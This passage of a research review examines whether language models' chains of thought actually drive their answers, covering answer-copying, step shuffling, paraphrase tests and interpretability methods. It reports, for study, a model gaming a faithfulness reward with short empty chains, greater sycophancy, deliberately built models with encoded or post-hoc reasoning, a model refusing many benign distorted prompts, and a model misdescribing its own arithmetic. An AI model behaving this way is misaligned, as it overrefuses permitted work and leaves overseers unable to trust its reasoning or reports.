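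Garcia tested the writing stage directly by having Qwen2.5-3B write its own chains for 200 problems and interrupting it after each step to ask for the answer. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete chain. The model could rarely answer correctly at the start, so the steps seem to have contributed to its answers.

### Where the number stands and how it is worded

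"Copying the last number" is only an approximate description of what the small models do. In another experiment, Liu left the correct chain and its answer in place and added a sentence with a wrong number. Qwen gave the wrong number 88 to 95% of the time and Llama 87 to 95%, depending on how close it was to the correct one. Liu then varied the words around the number:

| Added text | Qwen gives the wrong number (%) | Llama gives the wrong number (%) |
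|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating that the answer is X | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| A correction stating that it should be X | 77.0 | 84.6 |
| The number X alone | 44.8 | 26.0 |
| "Note: X" | 20.6 | 33.9 |

The number was in the same place each time, so position alone cannot explain the copying. The text has to present the number as an answer. Copying also depended on whether the number already had a role in the problem. When Liu added a subtotal from an earlier step, which would be 24 in the pencil problem, Qwen copied it 86% of the time, but Llama copied it only 25% of the time and usually gave the correct answer.

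The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia gave Qwen2.5-7B correct steps with a wrong answer at the end, the model gave that wrong answer in 59% of cases. This fell to 2% when the wrong answer was in a header above the question instead.

This affects the inserted-mistake test of faithfulness, in which researchers alter a step and see whether the answer changes. When Garcia altered the last third of GSM8K chains, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%, whereas altering the first or middle third did no harm. After Garcia removed the line that stated the answer, altering the last third only lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%. The larger drop therefore came mostly from changing the answer line, and doesn't show that the model does its important work in the last steps.

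Small models use earlier steps when the chain doesn't state an answer they can copy. Garcia also wrote 60 harder problems with chains that define the relevant quantities at the beginning and never state the result. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, solved 80% of them with the original chain, 70% when the last third was wrong and 3% when the first third was wrong.

### Do larger models copy a wrong answer?

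Liu found that the tendency to copy was much weaker in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but Garcia found it at full strength in several models of that size. The table combines their results. One column covers experiments in which Liu added a wrong answer after the correct one. The other covers experiments in which a wrong answer replaced the stated answer, with Liu's results in the first three rows and Garcia's in the rest. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model gave the wrong number.

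| Model | Wrong answer added | Wrong answer substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88–95 | 92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87–95 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12–19 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 59–100 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5–32 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 73 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | – | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | – | 1 |

The difference between the two kinds of test probably explains part of the conflict. A model that sees both 19 and 14 presented as the answer can choose between them, but a model that sees only 14 has to calculate to do better. Gemma's results differ in this way within Liu's own experiments, although the two figures come from different sets of problems. Wording and scoring also affect the results. Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer in 59% of cases with a plain answer line and 100% with a more emphatic one. The 100% includes answers with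 stray minus signs, and a strict count gives 30%, but the model never gave the correct answer by either count.

A wrong last line can mislead models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it is too early to say that these models usually reject wrong numbers. The effect is weaker in the two 14-billion-parameter models and almost absent in Qwen2.5-32B, which still answered 94% of the problems correctly. The models tested are few, and they differ in training as well as size. Training on reasoning traces did not remove the effect. When a wrong answer was added, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the chains of a much larger one, gave that answer 71% of the time.

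Correct steps also begin to offer some protection against copying a wrong answer in larger models than those Liu mainly studied. When the last number was wrong, correct steps made no difference to Qwen2.5-1.5B. But Garcia found that Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong answer line 95% of the time after wrong steps and 56% of the time after correct ones.

### Shuffling the steps

If a model takes its answer from the last line, the order of the other lines should hardly matter. Liu tested this by shuffling the steps of correct GSM8K chains. Shuffling all the steps lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 100% to 69%, but nearly all of that drop came from moving the step that contains the answer. When Liu kept that step at the end and shuffled the rest, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original. On longer chains, Qwen scored 61% with the answer step at the front, 69% with it three quarters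 of the way through and 99% with it at the end.

Shuffling was more damaging on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard whose answers are letters. Both have three options, so guessing gives 33%. On logical deduction, which requires working out the order of some objects from clues, Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 40% and Llama's from 43% to 9%. On a task about people who repeatedly swap objects, Qwen fell from 89% to 59% and Llama from 72% to 36%. Qwen lost almost 90% of its advantage over guessing on logical deduction and a little over half on the swaps.

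Liu had predicted such a drop because these chains contain no final number to copy. But the tasks also differ from arithmetic in how much the order of the steps matters. A line about who holds the ball after the third swap makes sense only after the first two, whereas "24 − 5 = 19" is true anywhere in the chain. Shuffling may therefore have destroyed information that any method would need, so Liu calls the result consistent with the copying account but does not present it as proof.

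Tolerance for shuffling does not prove copying either. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the lines of chains from three much larger open-weight models and had each model answer immediately from its own shuffled chain:

| Model | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | CodeElo (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 → 78.0 | 58.1 → 55.6 | 55.9 → 46.3 |
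| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 → 90.9 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 50.3 → 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 88.7 → 89.7 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 63.5 → 61.0 |

The order of the lines made almost no difference in mathematics and little in science, but it mattered in programming, at least for the two smaller models. To check whether GPT-OSS-120B was merely finding the answer in its mathematics chains, Chen and colleagues blanked out the answer wherever it occurred. Accuracy fell from 91% to 73%, so the stated answer helped, but in most cases the model did not need it. The model scored only 4% without a chain, so it must have used other content in the chain. In one problem, the chain finds two numbers, 21 and 49, and adds them to get 70. A model given 21 and 49 can redo the addition whatever the order of the lines. With the answer blanked out and the lines shuffled, GPT-OSS-120B still scored 71%.

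False answers did not distract the model either. Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence giving the answer as 123 three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91%. This distractor was easy to reject because the same number appeared in every problem and the true answer was still in the chain. Even so, the model was much harder to mislead than the 1-billion-parameter models, for which a single added sentence was enough.

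### Training a model to depend on its chain

If copying is harmful because the answer doesn't depend on the steps, one remedy would be to reward a model when its answer changes after researchers cut its chain or insert a mistake. But those edits change what the chain contains as well as whether it makes sense, and Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found that models exploit this. They trained Gemma-3-4B on logic problems and number puzzles. When the reward came from cutting the chain, the model learned to write short chains with little useful content, of around 350 tokens instead of 1,890. When the reward came from inserting mistakes, the share of chains in which the model corrected itself fell from 18% to 12%. Correcting fewer errors earned more reward because the model followed the inserted mistakes more reliably.

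Yu and colleagues instead reward a correct response according to how much shuffling the steps reduces the probability of its answer:

F = ℓ(original chain) − average of ℓ(shuffled chains)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Gemma-3-4B scored 46.8% on five kinds of puzzle it had not trained on when trained with both this reward and the usual one for correct answers, compared with 41.8% with the usual reward alone. When a planted hint changed its answer, its chain of thought also acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, up from 18.8%.

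Liu's experiments suggest some caution about what F measures, since in small models shuffling can lower accuracy just by moving the answer away from the end. Yu and colleagues found that their score changes little when they insert a sentence revealing the answer at different points in the chain. But they added that sentence to the original steps, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy from shuffling comes from moving the answer line itself.

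But the reward also made the model more sycophantic, at a rate of 0.218 compared with 0.139 under the usual reward, and the model refused fewer questions that have no answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that depends more on its chain also carries over more content that should not be in the chain, such as an answer to an unanswerable question.

### Copying that a calculation needs

Calculations also require copying, and a model can get a wrong answer by copying inaccurately. In the multiplication experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the model wrote out partial products and then had to repeat them in the final addition. Some of its errors came from repeating them incorrectly.

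Models can make mistakes even when they only have to copy. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the two models that had to reproduce a sequence word for word did so perfectly up to a few hundred items, then began to make mistakes. Models can also go wrong by refusing to copy. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), researchers inserted the correct solution into reasoning models' chains of thought, but the models often doubted or even discarded it. In one case, the model almost always went on to give a wrong answer.

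The objection is right that copying is not a problem in itself, but the harm that Liu and Garcia found remains. Copying is correct when the next step needs the copied number, but it does harm when it overrides relevant facts that the model could have used. The model is right to carry the 24 into the subtraction, which is about those 24 pencils. But 14 is the wrong answer because the question and the 24 together imply 19, which Qwen2.5-1.5B could often have worked out.

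Relying on the steps instead of the last number can also lead a model to wrong answers. Liu gave two Llama models chains with wrong steps but the correct final answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered only about 80% of the problems correctly, while the 1-billion-parameter model copied the final answer and got 99% right.

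## What changing the wording can and cannot show

Most of the edits described so far put a false number or a false step into a chain of thought. Researchers can also change only the words and leave every fact in place. Two of the criteria for reasoning are that the answer should stay the same when only the wording changes and that it should follow a change in the facts. If Ana gives away 8 pencils instead of 5, for example, the answer should become 16.

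A model that reasons from the facts of a problem should usually give the same answer when the problem is reworded. A stable answer is not enough to show reasoning, though, because a model that answers 19 to every question is also stable. Nor does a single changed answer rule reasoning out, since a pupil who can do the sum may still misread an unusual phrase. It shows only that the wording affected the answer. Many failures across different problems would suggest that the model relies on familiar phrases instead of the facts.

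Researchers have reworded chains of thought, questions and training traces, and some also use paraphrases to test internal features. An answer that stays the same after rewording means different things depending on which of these texts they changed.

### Five variants of the pencil problem

Suppose a researcher gives a model the pencil question with a finished chain and requires an immediate answer. A model that copies repeats the last result stated in the chain. A model that remembers the problem from training answers 19 whatever the text contains. A model that reasons works from the question and uses the chain only where it agrees with the question.

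| Variant | Chain | Copier | Recaller | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded chain | Four boxes of six make 24 pencils. Without the five she gave away, Ana has 19. | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Reordered steps | 24 − 5 = 19; 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| Last number changed | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 14 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Last number removed | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 changed to 8 in the question, old chain kept | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 |

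All three give the same answer to the reworded chain. The main weakness of paraphrase tests as evidence of reasoning is that a paraphrase normally keeps the numbers, so a model that copies the last number passes without doing any arithmetic.

The next three variants identify the copier, but none of them distinguishes the recaller from the reasoner. Only changing a fact in the question does that, and only the last row separates the reasoner from both of the others. This test requires keeping the old chain. If the model wrote a new chain ending in "24 − 8 = 16", a copier would also answer 16, and the test would then be about how the model arrived at the 16 in its chain.

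Real models do not fit these three cases exactly. The small models in *The Readout Shortcut* mostly copied numbers that the text presented as answers, so they might copy the 19 from the reordered chain. A model that reasons only from the chain would answer 19 in the last row, so a wrong answer there does not prove copying.

When a chain contains a false number, larger models behave more as a reasoner would. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that mathematical errors in a partial solution lowered accuracy by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT 5.2 and 3% for Qwen3-235B. The drop is hard to interpret because the errors were in intermediate steps. GPT-4o-mini carried the wrong value into its later calculations without flagging it, which means it was still calculating its answer rather than copying it.

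### Rewording the chain

Lanham and colleagues reworded chains to test whether a model might encode useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a human reader would not notice it. If it did, rewording the chain should destroy that information and lower accuracy.

A language model paraphrased the first sentence of each chain, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the tested model continued the chain from the reworded part and answered the question. The paraphrasing model was not given the question, to keep it from steering the reasoning toward the right answer. On almost all of the eight tasks, accuracy stayed close to its original level however much of the chain was reworded. The benefit of the chain therefore probably did not come from its particular wording.

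Lanham and colleagues did not paraphrase whole chains because, as they explain in a footnote, the model almost always states its answer in the last steps, so a complete paraphrase would trivially lead to the same answer. Having the model write the rest of the chain makes the test harder to pass but does not remove the problem. If the reworded beginning still contains the 24, the model can continue from that number without using the sentence around it. The experiment is good evidence against hidden codes in that model, but it provides little evidence about copying.

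### Three measures tested on models with known faults

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combined paraphrasing with two other edits. Let p be the probability that the model gives its original answer after its own chain, and p′ the probability of the same answer after the reworded chain. Their first measure is

Paraphrasability = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

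The score lies between −1 and 1. It is about 0 if rewording makes no difference and negative if rewording makes the answer less likely. Two other measures use the same formula with the opposite sign. For Necessity, p′ is the probability of the answer when the model is told not to write any reasoning. For Substantivity, p′ is the probability of the answer after a chain of the same length from an unrelated task. A positive Necessity score means that the model needs a chain, and a positive Substantivity score means that it needs the content of this one.

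Because the formula compares logarithms, the same drop in probability can produce very different scores. A fall from 0.98 to 0.96 gives a Paraphrasability of −0.34, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 gives −0.03. A confident model can therefore get a clearly negative score even when rewording hardly ever changes its answer.

Nobody knows for certain how faithful an ordinary model's chains are, so the researchers built models with known faults. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle: making a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. They used 5,000 examples per puzzle and trained the model in four ways:

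- The healthy model learned from correct traces.
- The encoded model learned from traces in which a fixed codebook replaced digits and key terms. In the island puzzle, 1 became "minnow" and 6 became "orca".
- The internalized model learned to write a trace for a different kind of puzzle before giving the right answer.
- The post-hoc model found the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write a plausible trace for it.

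The table gives the scores that the researchers expected:

| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | about 0 | positive |
| Encoded | positive | negative | positive |
| Internalized | positive | about 0 | about 0 |
| Post-hoc | about 0 | unpredictable | unpredictable |

As training progressed, each measure distinguished the model with the matching fault from the healthy one. Necessity distinguished the post-hoc model, Substantivity the internalized one and Paraphrasability the encoded one. The Paraphrasability signal was the weakest. In a check with different paraphrasing models and settings, the encoded model's average Paraphrasability was between −0.020 and −0.048, with standard deviations between 0.043 and 0.059. With that much spread, an average over many questions can still be reliably below zero, but we can learn almost nothing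 from a single chain's score. The signal was also clearest early in training and tended to fade later, most visibly on the island puzzle.

The faults were also easy to find. The encoded model had the whole codebook in its prompt. The post-hoc model still had the correct answer in its prompt when the researchers removed its chain, so it had little need for the chain. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that a model with none of these faults may still be unfaithful.

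Copying the last number is one such case. A small model that copies the 19 from its chain fails without the chain, so its Necessity is positive. It fails with a chain about calendar dates, so its Substantivity is positive. It succeeds with a paraphrase that keeps the 19, so its Paraphrasability is about 0. The healthy model gets the same scores. Researchers would need to add an edit that changes or removes the final number to tell the two models apart.

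### Renaming and renumbering the question

Rewording the question tests the whole process that leads to the answer, because the model has to write its own chain. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each. In the pencil question, "Ana", "pencils", 4, 6 and 5 would become slots. The versions test whether the answer stays the same when only the names change and whether it changes correctly when the numbers do.

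Of the 25 models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The difference was negligible for Llama3-8B and GPT-4o. New numbers affected accuracy more than new names. The researchers suggest that some models had seen the original questions in training, and they hypothesize that language models replicate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

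They also point to the variation in scores across the 50 sets, each of which contained one version of every question. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that makes occasional mistakes for any reason will produce a spread of this kind. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically differ by about 16 points. The expected gap is smaller if some questions are much harder than others.

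GSM-Symbolic also tested models on problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. A template that turned "but five of them" into a subtraction would give the same answer. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. A plain paraphrase would not have revealed this weakness, because the original problem contains nothing the model should ignore.

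Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison with 20 of the open models, all below 30 billion parameters. Their analysis accounted for the 50 versions of a question not being independent, and only eight models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers on average, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. For four of the eight models, the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers.

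The remaining failures had more than one cause. Phi-2 did worse on the new versions when it wrote its solutions in ordinary language, but not when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. It apparently set up the new problems correctly but made arithmetic errors. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. A wrong answer after renumbering may therefore come from recall or from harder arithmetic. The twelve other models may also have done slightly worse on the new versions, because a comparison with only 100 original questions can miss a small drop.

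### Newer models and harder tests

The drop is small in at least one newer commercial model. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from GSM-Symbolic. With a chain of thought, it solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the altered version in five. The pairs came from 100 templates, so a few awkward templates could account for the difference.

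Random variants of a problem may miss the ones a model gets wrong. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for difficult versions of each template by replacing one name or number at a time. They judged a version difficult if the model's activations while answering it were far from its activations while correctly answering other versions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B was 2.2% below its GSM8K level on random versions and 9.0% below it on the versions the search explored. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 9.7% and 17.6%. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% on the versions the search explored.

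These figures show that a model can solve most versions of a problem and still fail on particular combinations of names and numbers, although the steps are the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, six rounds of searching were enough to find sets of versions on which its median accuracy across the templates was zero. The figures don't measure how often users would see a wrong answer, because a search for failures will find more of them than a random sample.

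The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* of Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) keeps the numbers in competition problems unchanged but distorts the text in 13 ways. Some versions reverse the word order, and others arrange the text in a zigzag or mix it with a second problem. Most prompts explain how to undo the change. Average accuracy across all 13 fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer many prompts.

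The open models may have failed because they could not decode the text, and so never got to the mathematics. All the models did relatively well when the only change was to replace words with defined substitutes, the change closest to an ordinary paraphrase. The direction of the writing could matter more than the problem itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on one set of problems when the text ran back and forth in horizontal lines, and 65% when the same text ran up and down in columns.

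*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) compared textbook problems with newly written ones instead of altered versions. It tested 13 models on 98 textbook problems and 102 new ones, all about the forces in trusses. Ten models did better on the textbook problems, but the median gap was only 1.8 percentage points, so recall of published solutions cannot explain most of the models' success. The models could still have used templates, since the new problems were of a familiar kind.

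### Varying the wording in training

If training teaches a model particular phrases, changing the phrases in the traces should change what it learns. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested this with models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They had the larger Gemma-2-27B paraphrase human solutions to the MATH competition problems, with instructions to keep them correct and add nothing. They also had it write its own solutions, and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. The table gives the highest accuracy that two Gemma models reached on 500 test problems after training on each kind of trace:

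| Training traces | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17 | 30 |
| Human, paraphrased | 20 | 37 |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 19 | 32 |
| Model-written, correct answer | 23 | 34 |

For the larger model, paraphrased human solutions worked better than any other traces, although they contained the same mathematics as the originals. For the smaller model, the improvement was about 15 test problems. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases helped because they were closer to what the models would have written. But paraphrasing made the text only slightly more predictable to the model, as measured by perplexity, which fell from 3.996 to 3.873.

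Traces with wrong answers beat human traces partly because many of their steps were correct. The researchers examined ten such traces from Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model counted some combinations twice but still arrived at the correct total of nine ways to choose a program of four courses.

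Chandra and colleagues tested the effect of bad steps by mixing in traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% with no flawed traces, 18% when a quarter of the traces were flawed, 14% with half, 12% with three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Unlike the small maze models, Gemma-2-2B did worse when the content of its traces was wrong, though part of the decline may come from the wrong final answers.

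Models can also learn to recover from bad steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that included deliberately flawed traces. When a chain began with a misleading step, the resulting model solved 24% of the problems, compared with 19% for a model trained only on clean traces. Both models solved 41% of ordinary MATH problems.

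*Shape of Thought* used only one paraphrase of each human solution, so it shows the effect of more familiar wording but not of varied wording. The classic evidence for variety is a 2023 study of how models learn facts, in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small language models on invented biographies. Models that had read each biography in only one wording could reproduce it but mostly failed to answer questions about the person, even after training on such questions about other people. Models that had read several wordings could answer the questions. With one wording, a model can store a birthplace as the next words of a particular sentence. When the sentences vary and only the person's name stays the same, the model is more likely to connect the birthplace with the name.

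Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, comes closest to applying this idea to reasoning. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to math problems, using an adapter, a small set of added parameters that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. One version saw 579 solutions about eight times each. A second saw the same problems equally often, but with a new correct solution each time. A third saw 4,480 solutions to different problems once each. Sheikh then continued training each adapter on material that did not teach mathematics, and measured the percentage of competition problems that each version solved:

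| Solutions in training | Before further training | After everyday instructions | After a short, intense round of instructions | After puzzles with bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ones repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| New one at each visit | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Many problems, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

The three versions were almost equally accurate at first, so an ordinary test could not have revealed the difference between them. Repeating the same texts made the ability fragile, but repeating the same problems with fresh solutions did not. The first version solved new problems, and five further updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of its accuracy, so its fragility does not mean that it had merely memorized its solutions.

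The benefit of fresh solutions also has limits. The base model could already solve 94.7% of the test problems, so the training mostly taught it when to write out its reasoning. On an artificial skill that the base model lacked, the version with fresh solutions lost the most in later training. New solutions can differ in their steps as well as their words, so Sheikh's result is not about wording alone.

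Training on varied facts can improve robustness too. Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on versions of problems that it had got wrong, then tested it on unseen templates. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest versions and to 83.0% after training on the hardest. The gain carried over to problems with different steps, so the model had learned more than the solutions to particular templates.

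### When rewording changes the problem

A paraphrase test can also fail a model that reasons correctly, because rewording may remove a distinction that the answer depends on. For example, "4 boxes of 6 pencils" could become "4 boxes with 6 pencils", which might mean six in each box or six altogether. A model that takes the second reading can reason correctly from it and still get the original problem wrong.

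The sample paraphrase that Lanham and colleagues print changes the content of the chain as well as its wording. In the original chain, the model compares light and sound, concludes that their only similarity is that both are waves, and chooses option C. The paraphrase keeps the point that both are waves but drops the word "only" and the choice of C. If the question depended on there being no other similarity, a model that relied on the paraphrase would lack the deciding point. The paraphrasing model could not have known that this point mattered, because the researchers had withheld the question to keep it from inserting the answer.

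Templates can be ambiguous as well. In one GSM-Symbolic problem that Kutakh examined, Allan has 40 cannolis and buys 60 more. He also buys 40 fewer corns than "the number of cannolis", which could mean the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has, so he buys either 20 corns or 60. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the original version nearly every time. It failed on two of 11 altered versions with a chain of thought, and on nine of 11 when it wrote programs instead. Kutakh attributes the failures to changes in surface features, but the model may also have read the phrase differently.

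Researchers can check for such problems by having someone solve the reworded version without seeing the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. An ambiguous question can pass the second check if two models happen to interpret it as intended. Golikov and colleagues avoid this risk by using only changes that a program can reverse exactly, but the resulting text is so unusual that the model has to decode it before reasoning about the problem.

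## What internal features are and how they are measured

A paraphrase test can show that an answer stays the same when the wording changes, but not how the model produced it. In the pencil example, the model may compute the first 19 by subtracting 5 from 24 and copy the second 19 from the line above. Its activations may then represent a subtraction at the first 19 but not at the second, so the same token can come from different internal states.

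Different texts can also share an internal state. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The feature was active on "36+59" and also on two texts that contain no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The other was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where 1959 + 36 gives the year of publication, 1995.

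### Linear probes

A linear probe detects one property of the activations using a weighted sum. For example, a researcher can collect activations x from many problems and train weights w and a constant b so that the score w · x + b is high when the intermediate result is 24 and low otherwise. If the probe also works on new problems, the activations contain information about the result.

A flexible probe could find 4 and 6 in the activations and learn to multiply them itself, so probes need a control. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on a task that only the probe itself can learn, such as predicting arbitrary labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were at least 99.97% accurate, while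 probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 50%, so the real probes were reading something from the activations.

A probe cannot establish that the model uses the information the probe detects. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. Deleting the probe's direction from the activations does not settle whether the model uses the information either, because if the answer stays the same, the model may still represent the information in other directions, which a new probe could find.

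### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of candidate features from the activations without any labels, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to language models. An encoder turns an activation x into feature values f, and a decoder turns those values into a reconstruction x̂:

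f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes every active feature, so the network learns to represent each activation with only a few of them. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

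Suppose the activation at "4 × 6 =" is just two numbers, x = (3, 4), the dictionary has three features, and the decoder constant b_dec is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder calculation | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −2 × 3 + 4 = −2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.05 = 4.95 | 4.95 |

The reconstruction is 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.97, 3.96), and the reconstruction error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.495 and the loss is 0.4975. Features 1 and 2 could reconstruct the activation exactly with values of 3 and 4, but the larger penalty would bring the loss to 0.7, so the description that uses one feature has the lower loss.

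The penalty also makes feature 3 slightly too weak. A value of 5 would reconstruct the activation exactly, but the loss would rise to 0.5. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes this effect as a shrinkage bias that makes the recovered features less accurate.

Researchers, or a second language model, label feature 3 by reading the texts on which it is most active, because the calculation does not give it a meaning. If most of those texts involve 24 of something, they may label the feature "24".

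Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on activations from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each activation was a list of 4,096 numbers. On average, 85 features were active at a time, and they accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the activations. The researchers also multiplied each feature's penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, the network could halve the penalty without making the description any sparser, by halving every feature's value and doubling the length of its direction.

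A feature in a dictionary can stay inactive on some inputs it seems to cover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Similarly, a feature for 24 might stay inactive on "two dozen". When researchers retrain the same autoencoder from different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features reappear.

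A model may not represent a number as a single direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which no single direction can capture. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds are therefore candidates for further tests, and a model may represent 24 even if the autoencoder finds no "24" feature.

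### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model, but not how one feature leads to another. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons, and uses a few active features to predict the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) shows that transcoders split one feature's influence on another into a part that depends on the input and a part that is the same for every input.

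Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a kind of transcoder to draw attribution graphs, which trace an output back through the features to the prompt. The strength of the arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the value of the source feature on this prompt, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection when the attention weights stay fixed. The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether it becomes active.

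For "36+59" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph contains parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, another uses the 6 and the 9 to find that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was plausible but did not describe the parallel paths, which also appeared in the graph for this longer prompt.

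An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the model, because it describes a replacement model in which transcoder features stand in for the MLPs. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add corrections for each prompt that make the outputs match exactly, but the two models could still reach the same output by different mechanisms. When the researchers removed features from the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

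The fixed attention weights are a particular problem for studying copying, because a graph can show that information about the 19 moved from the last line of the chain to the final answer, but not why an attention head attended to that line.

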